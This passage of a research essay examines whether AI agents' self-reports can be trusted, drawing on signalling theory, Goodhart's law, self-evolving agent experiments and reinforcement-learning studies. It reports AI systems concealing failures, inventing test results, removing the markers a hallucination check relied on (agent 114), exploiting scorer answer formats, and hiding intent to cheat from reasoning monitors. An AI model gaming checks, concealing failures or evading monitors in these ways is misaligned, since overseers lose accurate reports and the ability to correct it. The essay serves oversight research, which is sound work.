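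Even a sufficient penalty may not eliminate concealment if new concealers keep appearing. With *pk* equal to 1, a concealer scores 0.46. If rewriting turns 2% of honest agents into concealers each generation, the two terms of the Price equation balance when concealers are about 9% of the population.

### Honest signals in animals

Biologists have studied a similar problem in animal communication. A peahen benefits from choosing a healthy mate, but an unhealthy peacock benefits from looking healthy. *Mate Selection* (Zahavi, 1975) proposes that some signals are reliable because they are a burden. A long tail makes it harder for a peacock to escape from predators, so a male that survives with one has overcome a handicap that a weaker male might not have survived. Zahavi contrasts this with a marker that merely happens to accompany quality, which low-quality animals can come to carry if the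 genetic link between the two changes. He also notes that a female can detect an exaggerated trait if she compares several traits, but not if she judges males by that trait alone.

Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, worked out mathematically when such signals are honest. In the model, each male knows his own quality and chooses how much to advertise, and females infer his quality from the advertising. If the arrangement is stable, better males advertise more, and males benefit when females rate them more highly, then females must judge correctly, advertising itself must reduce a male's fitness, and a little more advertising must harm better males less, relative to its benefit. If advertising harmed every male equally, poor males could copy good ones and females would start to ignore it.

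An agent can write "all tests pass" with almost no effort, whether the tests passed or failed. Only what happens afterwards can therefore make a false report worse for the agent than a true one. Grafen discusses a model by Enquist that works this way. Two animals compete for a resource, and each first gives one of two signals, which are equally easy to make. Strong animals use one and weak animals use the other. If both animals signal strength, they fight, so a weak animal that claims to be strong risks fighting a strong opponent.

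A penalty for concealed failures also makes false claims of success lose more points on average than true ones, as long as the check can tell them apart. Suppose the check wrongly flags a true report of success with probability *f*, and the agent again loses *k* points when flagged. The agent gains by reporting a real success only if *fk* is less than 0.5, and loses by hiding a failure only if *pk* is greater than 0.5. The penalty must therefore lie between 0.5/*p* and 0.5/*f*. If the check catches 20% of concealed failures and wrongly flags 2% of real successes, any penalty between 2.5 and 25 points will work. No penalty will work if the check flags both at the same rate. OpenAI's case for confessions relies on a similar difference, since it assumes that admitting a fault is easier than keeping up a lie.

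A stable signalling system can contain some cheating. Grafen explains that signals need to be honest only on average, because receivers will keep responding to them as long as doing so benefits them. Some edible prey have the bright colours of unpleasant-tasting species, and predators avoid them as long as bright prey are usually unpleasant. Similarly, if most reports are accurate, an overseer could have good reason to trust all of them, including the false ones.

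Other signals are reliable because an animal can't fake them. In their book *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper call such a signal an index. For example, a tiger scratches a tree as high as it can reach, so the height of the mark depends on the tiger's size. An execution log is similar, as long as the agent can't edit the code that writes it.

*Animal signals* (Krebs and Dawkins, 1984) describes signals as a means of manipulation. When one animal watches another for clues about its behaviour, the second can influence the first by changing those clues. Graders of agents have the same weakness. If a grader treats a table of passing tests as a sign of good work, an agent can raise its score by producing such a table.

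According to Noble's *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, Krebs and Dawkins expect signallers to become more manipulative and receivers more sceptical when their interests conflict, with signals taking more and more effort to produce. When the two sides have the same interests, they expect signals to become low-effort, like "conspiratorial whispers".

The second prediction applies to reports that help an agent's next version improve. If selection favours agents whose descendants do well, a parent's reporting habits spread when its notes help its descendants. The notes should then be accurate, but they may become so terse that a human reader can't follow them. Selection also makes them accurate only about what helps the score. For example, a parent might note that the grader never compares the summary with the database. That would be true and useful to the next version,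 but bad for the developer.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop working when people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a pattern in the data tends to break down once people use it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, each of which can affect a score that depends on self-reports.

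In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for favourable errors. Suppose the average agent reports 60% success, true success rates and reporting errors are normally distributed with equal variance, and the errors average zero. An agent that reports 80% then has an expected success rate of 70%. A developer can correct for this, and the agent with the best report is still the best choice.

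This stops being true if a few errors are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little harm, but if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. In a population of agents, a few that invent whole test runs could take the top places even if all the others made only small mistakes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses "strong" only for the worst outcome, in which raising the measure drives the goal towards its lowest value.

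In the extremal form, selection pushes agents into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, can be a reasonable sign of careful work. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes how an instruction to maximise coverage leads to tests that run every line but check nothing. It also gives the example of a category of 2,243 agent runs whose hollow implementations still passed an automatic check.

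The causal form occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. Rewarding agents for each problem they disclose could fail in the same way. Careful agents may disclose more problems, but an agent could also earn the reward by listing trivial ones.

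In the adversarial form, an agent whose goals differ from the designer's causes the failure. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models it studied too weak to manipulate their measure deliberately. Agents can now interfere with the measurement itself. One in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed code that helped to detect invented tool calls, although that case doesn't establish what the agent's goal was. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version of the adversarial form the cobra effect, after a story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In their model, the designer's incentive leads an agent to change something the designer overlooked or assumed would stay constant.

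Discounting high reports is a good response to random error, but it does little about concealment. If the developer in the worked example subtracted ten points from every agent's reported success, concealers would still be 28 points ahead. The developer would need evidence that distinguishes a concealer's report from an honest one, such as a comparison with the execution log.

### Where the biological analogy fails

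In Grafen's model, females who misjudge males leave fewer offspring, so selection improves females' judgement until they assess quality correctly. No such process improves an automatic grader. Unless a person changes the grader, it can keep giving full credit for false reports even after every agent has become a concealer. Grafen's result is therefore no reason to expect agents' reports to become honest without intervention.

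A designer can, however, choose the score. If it left out reported success, concealers would immediately lose their advantage, although the reports would then drift. The designer could also reward agents for reports that match the test results, but this works only where reliable tests exist, which is also where an overseer needs the report least. For other tasks, the designer could have people examine a random sample of the work in detail and base the penalty on what they find.

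Grafen also assumes that a male can't change his quality. An agent can become better at its tasks, so a penalty may lead it to fail less often and have less to hide. The penalty may also lead it to hide failures better, which lowers *p* and can mean that a penalty that was once large enough is now too small.

Variation also works differently. Genetic mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, but a language model that rewrites an agent may have read the scoring rules and the logs of earlier failures, which would let it write changes that are likely to raise the score. If it did this by adding concealment to half of the new agents, concealers would make up half the population in one generation instead of 22. Designers can also direct variation to protect honest reporting, for example by telling the model to keep failure messages intact and rejecting any change that removes them.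 Gurkan and colleagues found that the prompt's wording and the choice of model affected how quickly programs converged, so designers have some control over the bias.

Grafen calls an animal's signal voluntary if selection could have produced a different signal from an animal of the same quality, and he considers consciousness irrelevant. Likewise, the spread of misleading reports among AI agents is not evidence that the agents intend to mislead.

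Whether a penalty deters concealment depends on whether the agent can recognise which sessions will be checked. Suppose a developer checks 30% of sessions, finds every concealed failure in them, and deducts two points for each. If the agent can't tell which sessions will be checked, *pk* is 0.6, so concealment does worse than honest reporting. If it can tell, it does best to report honestly in those sessions and hide failures in the others. In the unchecked sessions *p* is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter concealment.

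## Evolution experiments with agents that learn from their own diagnostics

Some agents now improve by reading their own logs. A model reads logs of earlier sessions, works out what went wrong and rewrites part of the agent. The system then scores the new version. These experiments are a practical test of diagnostics, because a correct diagnosis should lead to a better agent. They can also let agents change the code that records their behaviour, which may raise the score without improving the agent.

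### From a log to a new version

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, describe the loop formally. An agent at round *t* is *A*ₜ = (*S*ₜ, *H*ₜ, *θ*ₜ), where *S* is its memory, skills, tools and context, *H* is its scaffold and the way it organises its work, and *θ* is the parameters of its model. Work on a task *q* in an environment *E* produces

(*z*ₜ, *τ*ₜ, *f*ₜ) = Execute(*A*ₜ, *q*, *E*).

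Here *z* is the finished work, *τ* is the execution log and *f* is feedback, such as test results. An update procedure *U* uses the log and the feedback to propose a new version:

*Ã*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*A*ₜ, *τ*ₜ, *f*ₜ).

The system then adopts the new version or keeps the old one. Some systems also archive weaker versions so that later rounds can build on them.

In the revenue session, *z* would be the corrected script and the new total, and *τ* would be the eight logged calls. Given the log, a model might propose that the scaffold retry any request that times out, because the agent gave up on the exchange-rate service after one attempt. The system would then run the changed agent on a set of tasks and compare its score with the old agent's.

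An agent can do its current task correctly without having improved. Zhou and colleagues require evidence that a change to the agent helps it with later work, compared with an agent that lacks the change. They also warn that developers often use related tasks to find a change, select it and report the final result, so an agent that has only adapted to one set of tests can appear to have made general progress.

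### Edits that come with predictions

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, built a loop in which every edit to the scaffold came with a prediction that was checked in the next round. They used GPT-5.4 for all three agents in the loop. The first attempted each of the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark at least twice per round. The second read the logs and wrote a report on each task, explaining the root cause of a failure or the reason for a success. The third read these reports, checked them against the original logs when necessary, and edited the scaffold.

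For each edit, the third agent wrote an entry listing the evidence of failure, the suspected cause, the fix, the tasks the edit should repair and the tasks it might break. After the next round, the system compared these predictions with the results and reverted edits that had not worked. The entries are self-reports because a model writes them, but nobody has to judge how convincing they sound, since they are tested in the next round.

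The score rose from 69.7% to 77.0% in one ten-round campaign that took about 32 hours. OpenAI's Codex, a human-designed scaffold, scored 71.9%. Some of the 7.3-point gain may be luck, because Lin and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to choose the best version and to report its score.

They also took parts of the evolved scaffold and added them one at a time to the starting version, which had only a tool for running commands. Adding the agent's long-term memory, which contained 12 specific lessons from earlier work, raised the starting version's score to 75.3%. Adding the new tools raised it to 73.0%, and adding a rewritten system prompt with 79 lines of general working rules lowered it to 67.4%. Chance could explain some of these small differences, but the agent seems to have gained more from notes about particular pitfalls than from general advice.

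Lin and colleagues compared the agent's predictions with the results over nine rounds. In the table, precision is the share of predicted changes that happened, and recall is the share of actual changes that the agent predicted.

| Prediction | Precision | Recall | Precision by chance | Recall by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that the edits would fix | 33.7% | 51.4% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
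| Tasks that the edits might break | 11.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 5.4% |

The chance figures assume random picks from all 89 tasks, so we can use them to estimate what happened in a typical round. About six tasks improved, and the agent predicted about nine improvements, three of them correctly. About five tasks got worse, and the agent gave about five warnings, but only one warning every two rounds was correct.

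Lin and colleagues cite the first result as a sign that the agent based its choice of targets on evidence, because it did about five times better than chance. This chance baseline is too low, since only tasks that sometimes fail can improve. If 30 of the 89 tasks had room for improvement, nine random picks from those 30 would have a precision of about 19% and a recall of about 31%. The agent did better than that, but less than twice as well.

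The poor warnings matter more for oversight, because a developer who approved edits by reading the entries would learn what each edit was for but would get no warning of nearly nine in ten of the tasks that got worse. Xu and colleagues found that coding agents usually knew the facts missing from their reports and gave them when asked. Here, however, the agent probably did not know what its edit would break, so asking it more questions would not have helped much.

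### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

Most of this evidence comes from the tasks that guided the edits. When Lin and colleagues moved the finished scaffold to SWE-bench Verified, it solved 75.6% of the 500 problems, compared with 75.2% for the starting scaffold, a difference of two problems. It also used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2, the finished scaffold raised the scores of models from three other families by 5.1 to 10.1 points. Those models had played no part in the evolution, but the tasks were the same ones that had guided the edits.

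Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They reran the loop with three models on a corrected version of the benchmark and compared it with trying each task five times with the starting scaffold. They switched off a component that collected ideas from existing agents, so that any gain would come from the feedback. The table gives averages over the three models.

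| Condition | Starting scaffold, one attempt | Evolved scaffold, one attempt | Starting scaffold, best of five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without test results | 68.2% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| With test results | 67.6% | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| On tasks not used for evolution | 63.2% | 63.2% | Not applicable |

The first row is the most direct test of learning from self-written diagnostics, because the loop had no test results, only the logs and the model's own judgement of them. The evolved scaffold did slightly worse than the original on average, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents' feedback to themselves is noisy and that repeated revision can compound early mistakes.

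With test results, the evolved scaffold gained about two points on a single attempt. The loop solved 79.0% of tasks at least once during the five rounds, less than the 82.0% solved in five attempts with an unchanged scaffold. Much of the apparent learning may therefore come from having several tries.

This comparison leaves out one advantage of evolution. A developer could reuse a better scaffold on new tasks without a test that identifies the right answer, whereas choosing the best of five attempts requires such a test for every task. But the evolved scaffold brought no average benefit on the 34 tasks that Wang and colleagues had set aside. They could have missed a small improvement, since one task in 34 is worth about three percentage points. They also ran half as many rounds as Lin and colleagues and made fewer attempts per round. Their experiment gives good reason to doubt that the loop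 learned general lessons on this benchmark, but a longer run might.

The same researchers found large gains in games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar visual games, and its score reflects how efficiently it plays compared with people. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold, 59.3 when it could revise its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write its own skills, tools and control code. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 under the same conditions. Some of this gain came from tools the agents wrote to observe the effects of their actions, such as frame_diff, which apparently compared successive screens.

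Wang and colleagues suggest that games leave more room for improvement and give detailed feedback at each step, whereas a basic command-line tool is already enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve. However, the agents revised their scaffolds separately for each game, so these results do not show that the tools would help in a new game.

Scores can also be misleading when ordinary programs are evolved instead of agents. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected 121 runs in which models repeatedly rewrote programs for mathematical problems and programming contests. They took the contest programs with the best public scores and scored them again on private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a program's public score improved while its private rating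 fell by 1,610 points.

### What a diagnosing model needs to read

The detail in the log affects how well a model can improve an agent. *Meta-Harness* (2026) compares three versions of a system that searches for better scaffolds for classifying text. In the first, the model proposing changes saw only the scores of earlier attempts. In the second, it also saw summaries written by a model. In the third, it could read the execution logs themselves, and this version did far better than the other two. The summaries may have done harm by leaving out details useful for diagnosis.

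But full logs can be too long to read. *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves scaffolds in four stages: it condenses the logs, plans possible changes, writes them and criticises them. Fixed rules then decide which changes to adopt. One round on 103 research questions produces about 10 million tokens of logs, which the first stage reduces to about 10,000. When the researchers replaced the four stages with a single agent that had to cut the logs to fit its input limit, accuracy was 86.4% instead of 87.4%, a difference well within the noise. The single agent used 14% more tokens, partly because the rules rejected more of its proposals.

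These results need not conflict, because summaries differ in what they keep. The HarnessX summaries contain each task's outcome, the parts of the scaffold involved, log excerpts as evidence and a history of earlier attempts. Lin and colleagues also gave their editing agent summaries, but kept the original logs available. Neither team tested which of these features mattered. On this evidence, the safest design is a summary that indexes the full log without replacing it.

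A model can misdiagnose a failure even when it has the whole log. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B on 1,821 recorded sessions from text games, simulated environments, shopping and travel planning. Two models had annotated the failures, and a human expert had settled their disagreements. The tested models had to identify whether each session contained a failure, at which steps it occurred and what the underlying mistake was. Both correctly judged whether there was a failure about 95% of the time, but fewer than 30% of their diagnoses were right on all three points.

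The researchers also tested whether a correct diagnosis helped agents avoid similar mistakes. They let an agent learn from a session with a known failure, then placed it in another session just before the same kind of failure would occur. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the failure in 48.5% of cases when all three parts of the diagnosis were correct, and in 37.3% when they were not.

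Finding the right step was not enough. Agents located the failure correctly in 745 cases, with an avoidance rate of 34.6%, and in 363 of these they also diagnosed it correctly. The avoidance rate in the remaining 382 cases, where the location was right but the diagnosis was wrong, must therefore have been about

(0.346 × 745 − 0.485 × 363) / 382 ≈ 0.21.

That is much lower than the 39.6% for cases where the model had not found the right step. A wrong explanation attached to the right step may lead an agent to change the wrong thing there. In the revenue session, for example, a model could correctly identify the step where the agent opened the January file but blame the file's age. Switching to a newer file would fix this one total, but the agent would be just as likely to use old data after the next timeout.

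This association may not be causal, because failures that are hard to diagnose may also be hard to avoid. Both models are well behind current ones. Still, the association is a reason not to judge a diagnosis by whether it mentions the right part of the log.

Even a correct lesson can lose its effect. In the text games, most methods avoided fewer failures when nine unrelated sessions came between the lesson and the test. Pelleriti and colleagues saw a related kind of forgetting in evolved programs, where about 30% of the lines that models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run.

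### How the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents

Lin and colleagues used separate agents to do the tasks and to edit the scaffold. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent does both, so a better programmer should also be better at rewriting itself. The name comes from a theoretical machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement, but Zhang and colleagues used a test instead of a proof.

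The system starts with one agent that has tools for running commands and editing files. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to its number of working offspring, and is never zero. The parent proposes one new feature, then receives the proposal back as an ordinary programming task. The system adds the resulting agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The agents cannot change the archive or the selection rule.

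Keeping weaker agents proved useful. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, and a system that built only on the latest version did worse overall. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% in a separate run. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools, made several attempts at a problem and chose the best, and kept a history of what they had tried and why it had failed.

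These gains carried over to new tasks better than those in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, and the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. One likely reason is that the starting agent had much more room to improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the agents, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models can do well on coding benchmarks with simpler scaffolds.

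### Test results that the agent invented

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes invented test results, which could mislead the agents because the loop depends on accurate logs. In one case, while working on the part of Django that starts a database program, the model invented results showing that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds. It then explained what each test had supposedly verified and said the speed was expected because the tests only imitated the real database program.

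The invented results became part of the agent's working history. Sakana AI, where some of the researchers work, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later took them as real and believed its changes had passed the tests. The false log could also have misled the agent's descendants, because each parent looks for its next improvement in its own logs and has no reason to examine untested code when those logs are full of passing tests.

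Zhang and colleagues then used the system to look for a way to stop agents from inventing tool calls. They kept most of the setup but replaced the usual score with one that measured invented calls, and ran 150 rounds. Each new agent worked on only three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that invents calls on one task is likely to do so on others.

Agents scored from 0 to 2 on each task. An agent earned one point if an automatic search of its logs found no invented calls. An agent that passed this search earned a second point if the model had used a tool every time the agent called the model. The second point presumably kept agents from scoring well by avoiding tools. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

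The check searched the model's own text for the markers that the scaffold put around real tool calls. The researchers told the agents to leave these markers alone. They also hid the checking functions while agents rewrote themselves, because they had found that objective hacking was more common when agents could see those functions.

### Agents 96 and 114

The line of agents that improved its logging without objective hacking led to agent 96, which scored 1.67. One remedy tried in this line was to delete a supposed tool result from the output when no tool had run.

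Deleting the invented text prevents the agent from mistaking it for a test result. But it also removes evidence, so a person who reads only the cleaned output could not tell whether the model is still inventing calls as often as before. A record of each deletion, kept where the agent cannot edit it, would let developers count the invented calls.

Agent 114, which removed the markers, reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications. Its new log format still recorded the name, input and result of every real tool call, so the change could have looked like ordinary tidying. A person reading the log would have lost little information, but the automatic search no longer had any markers to detect.

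The part of the score meant to measure invented calls may not have distinguished the two agents at all. If each point was all or nothing, agent 96's average of 1.67 over three tasks can only come from scores of 2, 2 and 1. It would then have passed the search for invented calls on every task, as agent 114 did, and lost its one point for a model call that used no tool.

Selection would then have made the problem worse. Agent 114 would have been about 20% more likely than agent 96 to become a parent if the two had equal numbers of offspring and the chance of selection were exactly proportional to score. Its descendants would have inherited a log in which the search could find nothing, much as concealers take over in the population model.

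Hiding the checking functions did not prevent this. The instruction to leave the markers alone revealed that they existed, and any agent could see them in its own code. A model that often tidies code could also have made the change as routine cleanup, and the change would have raised the score either way.

The researchers caught the change because the archive stores every modification along with the agent that made it. They could trace the agent with the perfect score back through its two modifications and read what each had changed. Sakana AI says this record exposed the problem quickly, but that preventing such attempts needs more work. Tracing changes this way is practical when successful lineages are short. In the 100-round runs that Pelleriti and colleagues collected, the final best program was typically only four to six modifications from the start, so a person could read its whole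 ancestry. A longer lineage would take more effort to check, as would a harmful change spread over several modifications that each look harmless.

This single run with a model from 2024 shows only that an evolved agent can disable a check on its honesty despite an explicit prohibition and without seeing the checking code. Sakana AI writes that agents removed the markers in "some cases", so agent 114 may not have been the only one, but it gives no count from which to estimate a rate. A newer model might invent fewer tool calls and so gain less from disabling a check, but it might also be better at working out what the check depends on.

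### A precedent from program repair

Evolution experiments produced this kind of shortcut long before language models wrote the mutations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018) collects many examples. In one, researchers evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output, stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, which left the scoring program with nothing to compare, so it gave that candidate and all the others perfect scores.

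The mutations in that system were simple code edits, made without any model that could understand the test or try to evade it. The case therefore supports a narrow reading of agent 114, in which a score that depends on a piece of evidence will reward the loss of that evidence, whatever caused it. A language model, by contrast, can read instructions and logs, and may need far fewer attempts to find the weak point.

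### Later systems that repeat or avoid the failure

Lin and colleagues blocked the method that agent 114 used. Their editing agent could write only inside the scaffold's folder. It could read the program that recorded tool calls, the program that scored the tasks and the model's settings, but it could not change them, so it could not disable the scorer or switch to a stronger model. They still describe the system as a research prototype without complete safeguards.

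Protecting the scorer does not prevent an agent from exploiting what the scorer accepts. *HarnessX* describes a case from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps of research. In round 10, the system added a new tool and changed the prompt and settings. Its written reason was to improve information retrieval, and accuracy rose from 74.8% to 79.6%. In the next round, the system analyzed its own logs and found that the tool had fixed retrieval on most of the newly solved questions. On the rest, the agent had exploited patterns in the format of the answers the scorer accepted, without finding the information. The system's next edit limited the tool to questions where a second search could confirm the answer.

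Neither the score nor the stated reason would have exposed this, because both kinds of success scored the same and the reason was true of most cases. Chen and colleagues argue that a score alone cannot distinguish such exploitation from real improvement, whereas a log can show how an agent reached its answer. In this system, though, the log helped only after the change was in use. The system's edits also covered every part of the scaffold, including logging, so its logs may be easier to alter than those in Lin and colleagues' system.

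In another case from the same paper, accurate predictions helped to conceal an honest mistake. An agent was learning to follow a telecom company's rules in conversations with customers. For five rounds in a row, the system added another reminder to the agent's instructions. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. The stage that criticises proposals identified all five additions as the same kind of change, but it approved a sixth because 41 of the 45 changes predicted across those rounds had come true. Compliance then fell to 80.7%, and the system took two more rounds to recover.

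The good record came from predictions about what each reminder would change, and the damage came from interactions that nobody had predicted. This is the same weakness that Lin and colleagues found in their agent's warnings. The scoring rule made it harder to see, because the system counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of passing is

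1 − (1 − *p*)².

When *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds falls only from 0.99 to 0.91. An agent can therefore become much less reliable at a task that the system still records as solved. Counting successes over more than two attempts would expose the decline earlier, but would require more test runs in every round.

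## Training experiments in which rewards reach the reasoning or the report

The evolution experiments kept or discarded whole versions of an agent. Reinforcement learning applies selection inside a single model, by strengthening the behaviours that score well over many attempts at a task. In an idealised version of this process, each update multiplies the odds of behaviour A over behaviour B by

exp(*η*[*R*(A) − *R*(B)]),

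where *R* is the average reward for a behaviour and *η* is the size of the update. If two ways of reporting a failure earn the same reward, their odds stay the same. If one earns slightly more, its advantage compounds over many updates, much as concealers spread through a population.

Developers can put direct pressure on diagnostic text by letting the grader read the model's reasoning and deduct points for its content. But a reward can also change text that the grader never reads, which is called spillover.

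### How a reward for the output changes the reasoning

Let *x* be the prompt, *z* the reasoning, *o* the output and *R* the reward. The standard training rule moves the parameters in the direction

E[*R* × (∇log π(*z* | *x*) + ∇log π(*o* | *x*, *z*))].

Here π is the probability the model gives to a text, and ∇ is the direction of change that would raise that probability fastest. The reward multiplies both terms, so it makes the reasoning that preceded a high-scoring output more likely, even if the grader read only the output.

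Suppose a grader reads only the closing summary of the revenue session and deducts a point if the summary mentions a failure. The summary mentions the timeout 90% of the time when the agent's reasoning discusses it, and 30% of the time when the reasoning leaves it out. Reasoning that omits the timeout therefore earns 0.6 points more on average. With *η* at 0.1, the odds of omitting it grow by about 6% per update, and the share of sessions whose reasoning omits it rises from 10% to 50% in about 37 updates. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) calls this route conditional, because later text depends on earlier text.

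The conditional pressure lasts only while the summary depends on the reasoning. If the model learns to leave the timeout out of the summary regardless of its reasoning, then reasoning that mentions the timeout gets the same reward as reasoning that doesn't. The model may still mention the timeout in its reasoning, but this no longer predicts whether the summary will include it.

Schulz calls the other route parametric. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the output, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training outputs to score highly with a preference model, which imitates human ratings. This training could also make the reasoning look more pleasing, although the preference model never reads the reasoning.

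A developer could block the conditional route by applying the summary's penalty only to the probabilities of the summary's words. Blocking the parametric route would require something like separate models for the reasoning and the summary. Either step alone would leave the other route open.

### Penalising suspicious reasoning

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, the first clear demonstration of direct pressure. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of solving the problem. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to do this. The researchers used a monitor to read the reasoning, then reduced the model's reward when the monitor detected an intention to cheat.

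At first this made the model cheat less and solve more problems properly. Under continued pressure, it stopped revealing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat, but still cheated at a significant rate.

Both results follow from the same penalty, which the model can avoid either by not cheating or by not writing about cheating. Early in training, when the model proposes a cheat in its reasoning, it usually goes on to cheat, so discouraging the text presumably discourages the act as well. Once the model sometimes cheats without saying so, those attempts receive the full reward and become more common. In the population model's terms, the training lowers *p*, the chance of catching a concealed failure, until the penalty no longer deters.

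In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewarding it for passing a visible set of tests and for reasoning that a monitor did not flag. They then selected a version that often failed a hidden set of tests without any sign of this in its reasoning. It cheated on 86.3% of the problems. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating programs and 2.9% of the others, so a flag had become slight evidence of honest work. Because the researchers chose this version for its concealment, the figures illustrate an extreme case rather than the typical effect.

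### Concealment without a penalty on the reasoning

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not fully protect it. Anwar and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which Hadida and colleagues supervised only a model's outputs. The model still learned to obscure its reasoning, and it also did so on tasks it wasn't trained on.

A model can also learn concealment from training documents. Haskins and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents, some of which were designed to make it hide product defects from customers. Others described a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and a threat of shutdown if the monitor found signs of concealment. None of the documents contained an example of obscured reasoning, and no reward was applied to the reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues repeated this training, the model denied a defect in 55.6% of the conversations where one existed, compared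 with 0.7% before the training. A monitor reading the reasoning caught only 39.5% of these denials. Public discussion of monitoring could have a similar effect if it enters training data, though such material would be far less concentrated in ordinary training data than it was in these experiments.

Rewarding the report itself can favour false confidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a test of the company's system for detecting cheating during training. The system flagged about 90% of a set of realistic cheats, but it did not reliably catch one in which a wrong answer was stated so confidently that the grading model accepted it. If such answers go undetected in training, the reward reinforces the confident wording along with the error.

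### Pressure to be brief

Long reasoning is expensive to generate, so developers have a commercial motive to shorten it. Anwar and colleagues measured the effect of shortening it in GPT-OSS-120B. They rewarded correct answers to science questions and penalized length only when all eight sampled answers to a question were correct. Answers up to the median length lost nothing, and the longest lost a full point.

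Another model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether it contained all the steps needed to reach the answer) and legibility (whether a person could follow it). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

| Questions | Before | After 100 updates | After 200 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
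| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (exams in many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The score fell on every set, including the two not used in training, but by much less than the length of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, the average reasoning shrank from 71 sentences to 24, while the score fell by 8%. The share of reasoning texts with at least one passage that clearly shifted the probability of the final answer went from 41.9% to 37.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Most of what the penalty removed was probably repetition or checking that a reader did not need.

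That is a mild result for an overseer who wants to follow how the model solved a problem, but it is less informative about hidden motives, because the rating covers only the steps needed to reach the answer. A remark such as "the grader will not check this" is not one of those steps, so a model could drop it under length pressure without losing points for coverage.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

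Anwar and colleagues also tested a way to repair the damage, by rewarding reasoning for how much it reveals about the output. For each prompt, the model produces *n* pairs of reasoning and output. The reward for pair *i* is

*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × [log π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log((1/*n*) Σₖ π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))],

where |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all the reasoning texts sampled for that prompt.

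Suppose the revenue agent makes four attempts, and one of them ends by using January rates. If that output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three attempts, the average is 0.275 and the bracket is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the probability is 0.3 after all four, the reasoning gives no information about which rates the agent will use, and the reward is zero.

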